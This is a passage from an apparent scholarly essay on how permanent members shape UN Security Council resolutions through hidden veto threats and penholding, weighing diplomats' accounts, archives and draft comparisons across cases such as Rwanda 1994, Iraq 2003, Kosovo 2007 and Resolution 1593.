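Gifkins relies here on a paper by the journalist James Traub and a memoir by Mukesh Kapila, who led the UN's work in Sudan at the time. Kapila knew first-hand about the warnings that reached the UN, but he also had a personal stake in the question of who ignored them.

Darfur fits the definition of a hidden veto only loosely, although the two governments did cause a delay. Gifkins's account does not show that others expected either government to veto a resolution. Their motive also differed from Russia's over Chechnya, since they wanted to protect a negotiation rather than their own conduct.

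Other former diplomats describe P5 control of the agenda. Finke quotes Colin Keating, a former New Zealand ambassador, who wrote that it had become commonplace for P5 members to exclude items they found inconvenient. They do not always succeed. In December 2014 seven elected members and the P3 jointly requested a meeting on human rights in North Korea, and the Council added the subject to its agenda despite opposition from China and Russia. *Elected member influence in the United Nations Security Council* (Farrall, Loiselle, Michaelsen and colleagues, 2019) draws on an interview with a former Australian diplomat for its account of this episode. The ten requesting states had more than the nine votes they needed, but without the P3 they would have been two short.

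### The Libya negotiations

*Power in Practice* (Adler-Nissen and Pouliot, 2014) is a detailed study of the negotiations at the Security Council, NATO and the European Union that led to the 2011 intervention in Libya. That March, the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised force to protect Libyan civilians. Ten members voted for it and five abstained, including China and Russia.

Using accounts from diplomats who took part in the talks on intervening in Libya, Adler-Nissen and Pouliot argue that influence depended on skill as well as on votes and military strength. They call this "emergent power". Diplomats gain influence during the talks when colleagues recognise them as competent, and can lose it again. Adler-Nissen and Pouliot conclude that seemingly trivial struggles over competence played a crucial part in the intervention.

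Lebanon, then the only Arab state on the Council, had more influence than its single vote would suggest. A diplomat involved in the talks described Lebanon as a channel between the Arab League and the Council, and said it told other members what they should do in its region. Lebanon also suggested the wording that ruled out a foreign occupation of Libya. Gifkins recounts that this compromise helped win support for the resolution.

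Lebanon, an elected member, proposed this limit on the use of force, though an outsider might attribute such a change to Chinese or Russian pressure. Lebanon may still have had possible vetoes in mind, since the wording could reassure a permanent member as well as an undecided elected one. Participants identified who proposed the wording, which a comparison of drafts could not show, but their account does not establish what would have happened without it.

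In the bargaining models, the same preferences and rules always produce the same text, so this kind of skill makes no difference. The Libya case suggests that skill can matter, but it was unusual because the Arab League had asked for action against an Arab government.

### How penholding arose

In the early 1990s the Council president usually led negotiations on a resolution, and all members took part. By the 2010s the penholder led negotiations and consulted the other permanent members first. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026), which draws partly on interviews with serving diplomats, describes this change.

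The fixed penholder roles date from about 2003, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Backgrounder on the “penholder” practice for drafting outcome documents (with Table)* (2023), on the website that accompanies Sievers and Daws's handbook. Other writers put the change a few years later. The practice seems to have begun as a way for France, the United Kingdom and the United States to stop competing with each other. Carne Ross, a British delegate from 1997 to 2002, recalled a "race" to circulate the first draft, because its author would chair the experts' talks. In 2001 both France and the United Kingdom drafted resolutions to revise the oil-for-food programme for Iraq, and the British text became the only one under discussion.

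The P3 appointed themselves as penholders. When Yemen came before the Council in 2011, for example, the United Kingdom took the pen without giving other members the chance to do so. Later that year India's ambassador, Hardeep Singh Puri, complained that penholding was a monopoly of permanent members "with concentration in even fewer fingers".

Besides drafting texts, a penholder usually requests meetings, organises visits to the country concerned and speaks first in the Council. Gifkins quotes a former German ambassador who said that whoever presents a text early "more or less determines the game". Other members then argue over the options in that text, even if they would have preferred something else.

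### Who holds the pen now

In 2019 the P3 held the pen on 30 of the 39 subjects that had a penholder, or 77 per cent. In 2026 they hold or share it on 34 of 45, or 76 per cent. Security Council Report derives the second figure from The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *2026 Security Council Penholders / Lead Countries* (2026). The two counts may treat shared subjects differently, but they don't show a large fall in the P3's share.

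In the February 2026 list, the United States is penholder on Iran, North Korea and counter-terrorism, among other subjects. The United Kingdom leads on Libya, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen, and France on Lebanon, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Russia is sole penholder only on a UN office for Central Asia, but it shares the role with the United States on the Golan Heights and much of the Syria file. Israel and Palestine have no fixed penholder.

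The P3 are even more prominent in the resolutions that the Council adopts. This breakdown of the 44 resolutions of 2025 comes from the lists in Security Council Report's study:

| Who held the pen | Resolutions |
|---|---|
| One P3 member alone | 28 |
| A P3 member and an elected member | 7 |
| Russia and the United States | 2 |
| Elected members only | 4 |
| China and Denmark, as successive Council presidents | 1 |
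| Nobody (elections to the International Court of Justice) | 2 |

A P3 member therefore wrote or helped to write 37 of the 44. The table leaves out drafts that failed.

The clearest recent change came in 2025, when China took the pen on Afghanistan, apparently its only such role. Japan had held the pen until its Council term ended in December 2024. China, Pakistan and South Korea then expressed interest in the role, and the United States objected to China taking it. In February 2025 China and Pakistan circulated one draft to renew the UN mission in Afghanistan, and South Korea and the United States circulated another. The Council asked its presidents for February and March, China and Denmark, to lead the talks on a merged text. China became sole penholder later that year.

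Diplomats gave Security Council Report one possible reason why the United States eventually gave way and accepted China's role on Afghanistan. In September 2025 China had misgivings about an American-backed resolution authorising a force to suppress gangs in Haiti, but it abstained and let the resolution pass. If this was part of the reason, China gained influence on Afghanistan by not vetoing a resolution on Haiti, and the connection does not appear in either resolution.

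### Writing nothing, or writing late

Gifkins observes that other members are unlikely to write a draft if the penholder does not. The Procedure of the UN Security Council warns that the Council may fail to respond to events that a penholder chooses not to address. Another member can submit a rival draft, but this challenges the established penholder, which can veto the draft if it is a permanent member.

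Elected members sometimes overcome this inertia. In March 2018 Bolivia, the Netherlands, Peru, Poland and Sweden wanted the Council to respond to the humanitarian crisis in Yemen. They first had to persuade the United Kingdom, as penholder, to request a briefing. The Council then adopted a presidential statement, a formal text that needs the agreement of all fifteen members. *Lessons from E10 Engagement on the Security Council* (Boutellis, 2022) gives this as an example of successful joint action.

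A penholder may drop a proposed text mainly because a state without a veto has reservations, though the outcome can look like a hidden veto. The United Kingdom, the penholder on Somalia, explored a new text on the future of the UN presence there before the current mission closes in October 2026. It did not go ahead, largely because Somalia, an elected Council member in 2025 and 2026, was uncomfortable with the idea.

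Timing gives the penholder another advantage. Talks on renewing a peacekeeping mission or a set of sanctions usually take two to three weeks from the zero draft to the vote. Penholders accept in principle that members need enough time, but Security Council Report notes that some penholders see long negotiations as a tactical disadvantage because they let others raise difficult issues. Elected members usually see a text last, often with little time left and a clear hint not to reopen what the permanent members have agreed.

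When a mandate is about to expire, members that dislike a late draft face more pressure to accept it, because rejecting it could end the mission. This matches the bargaining models, in which members accept more when their fallback is worse. A penholder that wanted a mandate to end could also circulate its text too late for agreement, although Security Council Report gives no example of one doing so deliberately. When members cannot agree in time, the Council usually grants a short extension, such as the three months it gave the Afghanistan mission in March 2026.

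The United States has recently been blunter as a penholder. Security Council Report says it opens with strong demands and then shows little willingness to compromise, including in talks on the missions in South Sudan and Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim. This is close to the take-it-or-leave-it offer in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

### What guidance on sharing the pen has changed

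A 2014 note by the Council president first put in writing that any member may be a penholder. The 2017 edition of Note 507, the Council's compendium of working methods, repeated this and provided for co-penholders, who share the role. Kuwait in 2018 and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2021 sought fuller guidelines but could not get consensus.

Members finally agreed on a separate note in December 2023. Brazil and the United Arab Emirates had started a draft among the ten elected members, France had written its own, and China had merged the two. Under the note, penholders should consult all members early, allow reasonable time for comments, and draw more on the expertise of elected members that chair sanctions committees. The Council included these points in its December 2024 edition of Note 507, which also encourages at least one round of talks among all members on any resolution that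 does more than extend a mandate unchanged.

Pen-sharing had increased before these changes. Germany and the United Kingdom shared the Libya sanctions and Darfur files in 2019 and 2020, and several more partnerships followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The 2023 note probably recorded this trend more than it caused it.

The P3 still decide when to share the pen and with whom. France declined to share the Mali file with Germany in 2019, according to Boutellis. In 2021 an elected member asked the United Kingdom about sharing the pen on Libya and was told that Germany had been an exception. Some later partnerships, including those on Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have lapsed. In others, the permanent member does most of the work and its elected partner lends the text credibility. Only three sanctions committee chairs have ever shared the pen on the subject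 their committee covers.

For many months in 2026, the Security Council's committees and working groups had no chairs because members could not agree on who should lead them. This was the longest such delay since the Council began recording these appointments in a presidential note in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the deadlock had lasted eight months by mid-August, mainly because of a dispute over the Iran sanctions committee.

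Sanctions committees oversee sanctions after the Council has adopted them. They work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members can block a decision, although Nahory wrote in 2004 that only permanent members did so regularly. Security Council Report finds that members increasingly hold up appointments to the expert panels that monitor sanctions, particularly when a panel's reports reflect badly on a permanent member. A state can therefore weaken enforcement without opposing the original resolution.

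### How elected members gain influence

Several studies argue that elected members have real influence in the Council. Farrall and colleagues base this view on interviews and workshops with former diplomats, UN staff, academics and members of civil society groups. Boutellis consulted representatives of fifteen permanent and elected members, mostly officials who coordinate political work at their missions.

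Drafters want unanimous support, which gives elected members something to bargain with. By Gifkins's count, 87 per cent of the 1,328 resolutions that the Council voted on between 2000 and 2020 passed with all fifteen votes. When the Council approved a peacekeeping force for Darfur in 2007, Qatar and Indonesia said in the public meeting that the drafters had addressed their reservations about earlier drafts. These statements are firmer evidence than most recollections because both states spoke on the record that day.

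That source of leverage may be shrinking. The Council adopted only 61 per cent of its resolutions unanimously in 2025, the lowest share since the Cold War. If penholders increasingly settle for nine or ten votes, they have less reason to accommodate the other members.

Regional standing also helps a member influence a draft. Penholders now treat the support of the three African members as a practical requirement for any text on Africa. Some of these members prefer to advise the penholder privately, because sharing the pen would oblige them to compromise and would take staff they may not have. Mozambique shared the pen with the United Kingdom in 2024 on the UN's office for Central Africa, and reportedly helped persuade Russia to accept a presidential statement. The Council had failed to agree on one since 2019, mostly because of a dispute over references to climate change.

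Elected members have achieved most when they wrote the text themselves, though permanent members could still veto it. In 2014 Australia, Jordan and Luxembourg led the drafting of the resolution that allowed aid to cross into Syria without its government's consent. Later elected members kept the arrangement going until 2023, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In March 2024 the ten elected members jointly drafted a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza during Ramadan, and the Council adopted it. The United States vetoed their next three drafts on Gaza, although all 14 other Council members voted for each one.

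In theory, elected members can also block a draft, because it cannot reach the required nine votes if seven of them withhold theirs. Secretary-General António Guterres has called the group a "sixth veto power", but Farrall and colleagues found in 2019 that elected members had not developed a practice of blocking drafts this way.

Elected members can also obstruct each other. Boutellis reports that when Ireland drafted texts on the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2021, the African and Caribbean members objected that Ethiopia was not formally on the Council's agenda. P5 pressure therefore only partly explains why the Council did so little.

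### How reliable the accounts are

Participants can report details that appear in no public document, such as who proposed a phrase or who turned down a request to share the pen. Outsiders can rarely check these reports. For instance, the suggested link between Haiti and Afghanistan rests largely on what unnamed diplomats said in April 2026, and they may have been repeating what others in New York believed.

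Almost everyone involved also has an interest in how these negotiations are described. China and Russia say that the P3's drafting methods drive members to abstain or cast vetoes. The P3 blame Russian obstruction, and in 2025 a British parliamentary committee praised the United Kingdom's penholding as inclusive and democratic. Former elected members may exaggerate either the pressure they faced or their success in resisting it. Governments also fund some of the research. Germany, a prominent advocate of pen-sharing, funded Security Council Report's study of penholding, and South Korea supported Boutellis's.

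The accounts are most convincing where people with opposing interests agree. Elected members, China and Russia all say that the P3 dominate drafting, and the P3 do not deny it but defend it by citing their experience and resources. Interviewees show no similar agreement on how often permanent members threaten vetoes. They tend to recall dramatic confrontations and successful campaigns, and none of these studies took a random sample of negotiations. The studies can therefore show that a practice exists, but not even roughly what share of drafts it affects.

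A diplomat who remembers a negotiation accurately may still not know what another government intended, because ambassadors often act on instructions from their capitals. The Netherlands, for example, used a "traffic-light" system to separate decisions its mission could make alone, decisions that needed input from the capital, and decisions the capital had to make. If an ambassador says that the capital cannot accept a paragraph, other diplomats may delete it without learning whether the government would have vetoed the text.

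## Archives and case records: drafts that were dropped or never written

Government papers can sometimes show whether a state really meant to veto a draft, because they include the instructions ambassadors received and the reports they sent home. Most dropped drafts leave no such public record. Security Council Report explained in 2015 that a blocked draft enters the record only if its sponsor circulates it as a Council document, which sponsors seldom do unless they expect it to pass.

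Even when papers show that a sponsor gave up a draft, a veto threat may not be the reason. The draft may have lacked nine votes anyway, nobody may have been willing to supply the troops it called for, or the sponsor may have found a way to act without the Council. A hidden veto is a convincing explanation only if the sponsor expected a permanent member to vote no and would otherwise have had the votes and the will to go ahead.

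### Rwanda, April to May 1994

In October 1993 the Council created the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), a peacekeeping force of about 2,500, to help carry out a peace agreement between Rwanda's government and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down a plane carrying the presidents of Rwanda and Burundi. Government soldiers and militias then set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority, and about 800,000 people died in roughly a hundred days. After ten Belgian peacekeepers were murdered, Belgium announced that it would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the force.

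Nahory argues that hidden vetoes by France and the United States kept the Council from acting, and that the two governments also weakened its description of the crime. Two sources can be used to test this account. The 1999 report of a UN-commissioned independent inquiry, hosted by ReliefWeb, draws on the UN Secretariat's notes of closed consultations. *Inside the UN Security Council* (Dobbs, 2014) presents a selection from nearly 300 diplomatic cables, including British, Czech, New Zealand and American reports on the same talks.

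On 13 April Nigeria presented a draft on behalf of the Council's non-aligned members. It would have enlarged UNAMIR and given it a role in restoring law and order. An American cable on that day's talks appears in *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), a collection from the National Security Archive at George Washington University. According to the cable, Brazil, Djibouti and Nigeria wanted the force to protect civilians, but several other members thought this nearly impossible even with far more troops. The prevailing view was that the UN could neither take on enforcement under Chapter VII nor abandon Rwanda altogether.

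The next day the Council's president, Colin Keating of New Zealand, worked with France and Nigeria on new wording for the disputed paragraph, which they hoped would meet American concerns. The new wording dropped the promise of more troops and gave the warring parties five days to agree to a ceasefire. If they agreed, the Council would review UNAMIR's mandate, and if they did not, it would reconsider whether the force should stay. The American mission told Washington that this would not commit the United States to much. Nigeria was already helping to weaken its own proposal while the American mission was still waiting for instructions.

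Those instructions came on 15 April. The State Department's *Talking points on UNAMIR withdrawal* (1994) told American diplomats to give the highest priority to withdrawing all UNAMIR personnel and to "oppose any effort to maintain a UNAMIR presence in Rwanda". They also noted that withdrawal did not require a resolution. According to the UN inquiry, the United States told the Council that day that it would accept only withdrawal if members had to decide immediately. But when Russia and the United Kingdom backed a much smaller force, the United States said it could accept that too.

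Washington was thus more open to keeping a small force than the instructions suggest, but nothing in this exchange suggests that it would have accepted a larger one. Keating told the Council in 2014 that the negotiations had made it "absolutely clear" that a draft to strengthen UNAMIR would meet a veto. The statement is on France Génocide Tutsi, a website that collects documents on the genocide. Keating was speaking twenty years later, but the instructions of 15 April, which amount to an implicit threat, support his recollection.

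The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, may have hardened the American position. On 13 April he wrote to the Council that UNAMIR's work would become "untenable" unless an equally well-equipped contingent replaced the Belgians, and that plans for a possible withdrawal were under way. The Secretariat explained the next day that the letter was not a recommendation to leave. In a 2014 conference transcript from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, a speaker says that governments, particularly the American one, read it differently. But the letter cannot have started the American push. Dobbs quotes a cable of 12 April in which the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, had already proposed taking the lead in evacuating most of the force.

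### Why the Council voted to cut the force

On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to reduce UNAMIR to about 270 people. A hidden veto cannot fully explain this decision. UNAMIR's mandate ran until 29 July, so cutting the force before then needed nine votes in favour, and a permanent member that can veto a larger force cannot use that power to make others vote for a smaller one.

Some members voted to reduce the force because it was already falling apart. Bangladesh, another major contributor, was growing nervous about keeping its troops there. The day before the vote, the British ambassador, David Hannay, argued that the Council should reduce the force deliberately rather than let the contributors do so. At a meeting of American officials on 21 April, Susan Rice of the National Security Council staff noted that the UN's military adviser, Maurice Baril, wanted to withdraw 900 peacekeepers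 that night. Rice also wrote, "How do we protect people if forces are withdrawn?", according to the National Security Archive's *22 Years Later US Still Classifying Bombshell Plan to Pull Peacekeepers Out* (2016).

Nigeria said in closed consultations that the non-aligned members preferred to strengthen UNAMIR but could not support doing so because the political will was lacking. Its ambassador, Ibrahim Gambari, gave a similar explanation in a 2004 PBS interview, *Ibrahim Gambari*, calling the reduction the "least bad" option and citing pressure within the UN to reach consensus.

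A draft to strengthen the force probably did not have nine votes. The Council's five non-aligned members were Djibouti, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan and Rwanda, whose ambassador represented the government responsible for the genocide. They needed four more votes. Brazil and New Zealand might have joined them, but Argentina's ambassador privately said that UNAMIR should leave. Hannay had told the Council on 14 April that protecting civilians was "simply not achievable" with the resources available.

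The public record contains little of this argument. In the meeting record (UN Security Council, 1994), one delegation regrets that none of the three options before the Council was completely satisfactory. The United States had demanded complete withdrawal in closed talks, where Nigeria had also explained why it was giving up the stronger option.

### The second attempt to strengthen UNAMIR

By the end of April, estimates of the dead had reached 200,000, and Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to consider forceful action. The Council replied with a letter asking for contingency plans. According to an American cable of 6 May, Edward Walker, the American deputy ambassador, said that the United States could not accept any hint of a future Chapter VII operation, so members deleted the references to restoring law and order from the letter.

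The cable directly links an objection to a deletion, which documents about closed talks rarely do. But the Council approves such letters by consensus, so a member without a veto could also have delayed this one.

Two draft resolutions were circulating by then. The non-aligned draft proposed Chapter VII action to restore law and order, while the New Zealand draft proposed humanitarian aid and protected areas for civilians. Members put off discussing both until the Secretariat produced its plans. According to the inquiry, Chinmaya Gharekhan, Boutros-Ghali's representative to the Council, had reported on 3 May that no delegation supported enforcement action.

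By 12 May, Argentina, China, the Czech Republic, France, New Zealand, Russia, Spain and the United Kingdom all favoured a humanitarian operation along the lines of New Zealand's draft. Without those eight and the United States, the non-aligned draft could have won at most six votes. New Zealand wanted Chapter VII authority even for its narrower operation, but China preferred Chapter VI. The non-aligned draft would probably have failed even without American opposition.

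The case for a hidden veto is stronger for the resolution the Council adopted. The Secretary-General had recommended 5,500 troops and urged speed. The United States proposed sending them in phases, with a Council review after the first. France, New Zealand, Spain and non-aligned members strongly objected. After ten hours of debate, the Council settled on a compromise that, according to an American cable, kept "the substance of US changes, if not their original form". Resolution 918 of 17 May authorised all 5,500 troops, but its first phase only returned military observers from Nairobi and brought one battalion in Kigali up to full strength.

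If all five non-aligned members were among the objectors, the opponents of the American changes had eight votes and needed one more. The possibility of an American veto may well have prevented them from insisting on a faster deployment. But the United States also had British and Argentine support for the compromise, and its case rested partly on practical questions, such as whether the troops and equipment existed.

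On 8 June the Council approved the immediate deployment of the first two phases together, but by 25 July UNAMIR still had only 550 troops. No veto was blocking deployment by then, but the shortage was partly a result of the same reluctance. Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania had offered soldiers, but African governments wanted to know who would pay for and equip them. Gambari described a "chicken and egg" problem in which African states waited for details of the force while the Secretary-General waited for their commitments. Rich countries, including the United States, could have done more to break this deadlock without another resolution.

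### France and the word "genocide"

The evidence for a hidden French veto is much weaker. In April France preferred the option that kept most of UNAMIR in Rwanda, and in May it opposed the American plan for a slower deployment. It also resisted blaming Rwanda's government, which it had long supported. But American diplomats evidently did not expect a French veto. On 30 April the American mission predicted that France and Rwanda could block a presidential statement, which needed consensus, but that France "would likely be shamed into voting in favor of a resolution".

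Other members besides France and the United States helped keep the word "genocide" out of the Council's texts. When the Czech Republic proposed a statement accusing Rwanda's government of genocide, Rwanda's ambassador persuaded other non-aligned members to block the word, according to a British cable cited by Dobbs and a handwritten note by Keating on the draft. In June the Council changed "genocide" to "acts of genocide" in an American draft after China objected. It passed only that weaker phrase, but Nahory is still wrong to claim that the Council could not even pass a resolution containing the word.

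Keating later put more emphasis on the permanent members, saying in a speech reported in News Sniffer's *Apology Over Rwanda Genocide* (2014) that most of them, including France and the United States, had objected to condemning the genocide. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can resist condemning a genocide without being the one that removes the word from a draft. But the note written at the time is better evidence of who blocked the word in April 1994.

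### Iraq, March 2003

In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. On 24 February 2003 Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States presented a draft of a second resolution, declaring that Iraq had failed to take that opportunity. The sponsors wanted the draft as political and legal support for an invasion, although it did not expressly authorise force. On 7 March they added a deadline of 17 March for Iraq to comply.

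On 5 March the foreign ministers of France, Russia and Germany announced that they would not let a resolution authorising force pass. Five days later President Jacques Chirac said on television that France would vote no whatever the circumstances, and Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, said that Russia would vote against the draft. Nahory regards the French threat as unusual because France made it publicly, confident that worldwide support would help other members resist American pressure.

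On 17 March the sponsors announced that they would not seek a vote, and the invasion began three days later. The sequence looks like a textbook hidden veto, but the draft probably never had nine votes. Council members were divided as follows:

| Position on the draft | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Bulgaria, Spain, United Kingdom, United States | 4 |
| Opposed | China, France, Germany, Russia, Syria | 5 |
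| Undecided | Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico, Pakistan | 6 |

The sponsors therefore needed five of the six undecided members and lobbied them intensively. A leaked memo showed that the US National Security Agency had asked its British counterpart to help spy on several of those members' delegations. The United Kingdom proposed a list of tests that Iraq could meet to avoid war. Chile suggested allowing more time, but the United States rejected the idea.

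In the same television interview, Chirac said the draft would probably fall short of nine votes, in which case France's no would not be a veto. The threat mattered only if the sponsors first won over the undecided members.

The sponsors' behaviour also suggests that they lacked the votes. On 6 March President George W. Bush had promised to call for a vote whatever the count, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had suggested that the United Kingdom might disregard an "unreasonable" veto. If they had had nine votes, they would have had good reason to make France use its veto, as the United States later made China and Russia do over Venezuela. British ministers blamed France for the impasse, but Britain's official inquiry into the war concluded in 2016 that military action had not had majority support in the Council.

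The French threat may still have affected the count. Governments in Chile and Mexico had little reason to defy public opinion at home for a resolution that France would veto anyway. British officials argued at the time that Chirac's announcement had removed the pressure on undecided members to compromise. But those members also had independent reasons to hold back, because weapons inspectors were still working in Iraq and had asked for more time. The available evidence cannot show how they would have voted if France had not threatened a veto.

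### Kosovo, 2007

After NATO's war in 1999, the Council placed Kosovo under UN administration and left its final status open. In March 2007 the UN envoy Martti Ahtisaari recommended independence under international supervision. Kosovo's leaders accepted the plan, but Serbia rejected it. Russia insisted on a settlement that both sides could accept, which in effect gave Serbia a veto.

In May, Western governments circulated a draft endorsing Ahtisaari's plan. When Russia objected, they revised it to allow another 120 days of talks, after which the plan would take effect automatically if the two sides had not agreed. Russia objected again. In July the sponsors removed the automatic step, so the Council would have had to revisit the matter after the talks. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that even this version pointed towards independence. On 20 July the sponsors put the draft on hold.

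The Kosovo case is fairly persuasive because the sponsors repeatedly revised the text towards Russia's position, then gave up when Russia still refused. Public statements and news reports show this sequence without archives, but they do not show how much the sponsors thought Russia might concede.

The Council never voted on the draft, so it is unclear whether it had enough support. Five of its sponsors, Belgium, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, sat on the Council, while Germany did not. They needed four more votes from the nine remaining members, excluding Russia. Slovakia's support was doubtful because its parliament had declared in March that full independence for Kosovo was not in the interest of regional stability. Indonesia and South Africa were also cautious. Some changes to the draft may have been meant to win over these elected members, who had their own reasons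 to prefer further talks.

The sponsors also had less to lose than most by dropping their draft. The European Union, Russia and the United States led another round of talks, which ended in December without agreement. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promptly recognised it, and the European Union sent a police and justice mission without a new resolution. Russia's opposition kept the 1999 resolution legally in force but did not prevent independence.

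The sponsors intended to recognise Kosovo anyway, but a veto might have made recognition more awkward, because Serbia could have pointed to the Council's refusal to approve independence. The sponsors therefore had a reason to withdraw the draft.

### Climate and security, 2020 and 2021

In 2020 Germany, then an elected member, worked with other Council members on a draft about how climate change affects international security. It would have asked the Secretary-General to appoint a special envoy on the subject and report to the Council. The Trump administration opposed the text, and diplomats expected an American veto. Germany held a public debate on climate and security in July, during its month as Council president, but did not put the draft to a vote.

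The American position changed when Joe Biden became president in January 2021. Ireland and Niger, both elected members, drafted a new text that would have asked the Secretary-General for a report on the security risks of climate change and made these risks part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. More than 110 UN member states co-sponsored it, but Russia vetoed it on 13 December 2021. Twelve members voted in favour, India also voted against, and China abstained. Security Council Report lists climate among several subjects on which Russia has vetoed alone in the past decade while China abstained.

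The veto record therefore contains nothing for 2020 and one Russian veto for 2021. In both years, sponsors prepared a text and at least one permanent member opposed it. The main differences were which member objected and whether the sponsors insisted on a vote. By 2021 they had wide support to show in a vote, including from the United States.

In the official count, all the obstruction on this subject appears to come from Russia. That is misleading, because the expected American veto was enough to explain why Germany stopped in 2020. It would also be misleading to treat the two years as a single obstacle that passed from one government to another, because the drafts were different and Russia and China had already expressed doubts about the Council's involvement in 2020. Russia might have vetoed the German text that year even if the United States had abstained.

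The evidence for 2020 comes mainly from diplomats' accounts and reporting based on them. A German cable recording an American warning would show how explicit the warning was, and American instructions would show whether Washington had decided to vote no.

### Comparing the strength of proof

France and Russia made the clearest veto threat, over Iraq, but that case is not the best evidence that a threat blocked a draft, because the resolution probably lacked the votes to make a veto necessary. The threat against the climate draft is less well documented, but that draft had broader support.

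| Draft | How the opposition is known | Would it otherwise have had nine votes? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger UNAMIR, April 1994 | Instructions, cables and UN notes | Doubtful | Peacekeepers were leaving and others thought the task impossible |
| Faster deployment of UNAMIR, May 1994 | American cable and UN notes | Possibly | Troops and equipment were not available |
| Second resolution on Iraq, 2003 | Public announcements | Probably not | Undecided members had their own objections |
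| Kosovo's status, 2007 | Public statements and successive drafts | Probably | Sponsors could recognise Kosovo without the Council |
| Climate and security, 2020 | Diplomats' accounts and news reports | Probably | Russia might also have vetoed it |

Kosovo is the best overall example of a hidden veto, because the sponsors changed the text in response to Russia's objections and stopped when the changes failed to win Russia over. Rwanda is by far the best documented case, but the evidence is mixed. The documents are stronger evidence of an American hidden veto against a larger or faster force than of a French one, and they show that many other governments were also unwilling to act.

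Archives can reveal what a government told its diplomats but kept from other Council members. They can also show what one government expected of another, such as the American prediction that France would not veto a resolution on Rwanda. Diplomats interviewed years later may find it hard to separate such expectations from what they know happened next.

Papers from several governments also make it harder for one of them to hide its role. American reviewers blacked out the call for UNAMIR's complete withdrawal when they released a State Department cable about 15 April 1994. The National Security Archive pointed out that Czech, New Zealand, British and UN documents had already disclosed that call.

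The archival record is also biased. Diplomats write cables partly to impress their superiors, and governments choose which ones to release. In 2014 Dobbs reported that American agencies were still withholding thousands of documents on Rwanda and that the Clinton presidential library had not processed a request for more than a hundred emails and memoranda. The cables Dobbs presents come from British, Czech, New Zealand, American and UN officials. They include China's and Russia's positions only as other diplomats reported them, so they show much less about what those two countries would have vetoed.

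## Comparing drafts: what was removed before adoption

When earlier drafts of a resolution survive, researchers can compare them to see what was removed before adoption. They list every phrase that was deleted, added or changed, then look for evidence tying each change to a particular member's objection, such as a rival text, an explanation of a vote or a diplomat's account.

The third step is the hard one because members without a veto also win changes, as they did with the Hormuz draft. But Gifkins found that veto threats more often strip a draft of some provisions than block it altogether, so adopted resolutions are a sensible place to look for their effects.

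### Resolution 1539: a change outside the draft

In November 2003 Secretary-General Kofi Annan reported to the Council on the use of child soldiers. The report named fifteen armed conflicts, including those in Northern Ireland and Chechnya. In January 2004 France presented a draft resolution based on the report. According to Nahory, the United Kingdom and Russia strongly objected to the term "armed conflicts" for these two places, especially because the resolution would have subjected them to monitoring.

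The UN Secretariat then corrected the report's reference to Northern Ireland in February, which the Taipei Times (2004) described as a step to satisfy Britain. Russia asked for a similar change on Chechnya. On 21 April, Caucasian Knot's *UN* (2004) reported that the Secretariat had agreed, and that the corrected text mentioned only "illegal armed units" in Chechnya. The Council adopted Resolution 1539 unanimously the next day.

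Someone who compared only the drafts of the resolution could miss all this. The reference number shows that the Secretariat corrected the report twice, but not who asked for the corrections.

British and Russian influence on the wording is fairly clear, but there is less evidence of a veto threat. Nahory infers one from the two governments' refusal to support the text and quotes no warning from either. Britain had a reasonable case on the merits, because a peace agreement had been in place in Northern Ireland since 1998. Russia's case was weaker, because its forces were still fighting separatists in Chechnya.

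It is also unclear how much the corrections changed the resolution. Its main demand was that armed groups in six countries, including Afghanistan, Liberia and Somalia, prepare plans within three months to stop recruiting children. The demand did not cover the other nine conflicts in Annan's report, which included Colombia, Nepal and Sri Lanka as well as Chechnya and Northern Ireland. British and Russian pressure is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason it was limited to six countries.

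### Resolution 1593: an exemption added

A veto threat can also add wording to a draft. In March 2005 the Council considered referring the atrocities in Darfur to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Sudan had not joined the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, so the court needed a referral from the Council. The United States had not joined either and objected to the court having any power over citizens of non-member states.

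On 31 March the Council made the referral in *Resolution 1593 (2005)*, with an exemption for personnel from states other than Sudan that are outside the Rome Statute. Only the contributing state's own courts may try these personnel for acts connected with operations in Sudan that the Council or the African Union has set up or authorised, unless that state waives the exemption.

Eleven members voted in favour, while Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstained. The New York Sun's *Security Council Approves Measure To Prosecute Sudan War Crimes* reported that Washington agreed not to veto the resolution once it had a guarantee that Americans in Sudan would be safe from prosecution. Anne Patterson, the acting American ambassador, said the text gave Americans "complete protection". Gifkins also writes that the United States obtained the exemption after threatening a veto.

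The exemption can be tied closely to the veto threat because it was of little use to any other member whose vote mattered. Human Rights Watch (2005), which was campaigning for a referral, reported that a wide majority of the Council already supported one a week before the vote. The only vote the exemption clearly changed was the American one, from a veto to an abstention.

The United States also made a concession by letting the case go to a court it opposed. In the Security Council's record of the meeting, it said it would have preferred a hybrid tribunal in Africa and still did not agree to the referral. The result was therefore a compromise, even though a threat had shaped it.

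The French draft circulating a week before the vote already offered possible immunity, which Human Rights Watch described as covering personnel in UN operations in Sudan. The adopted wording seems broader, since it also covers African Union operations. Comparing only these two texts would show that the exemption grew, but might miss that the French draft already accommodated American objections.

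### Resolution 2467: a paragraph cut in stages

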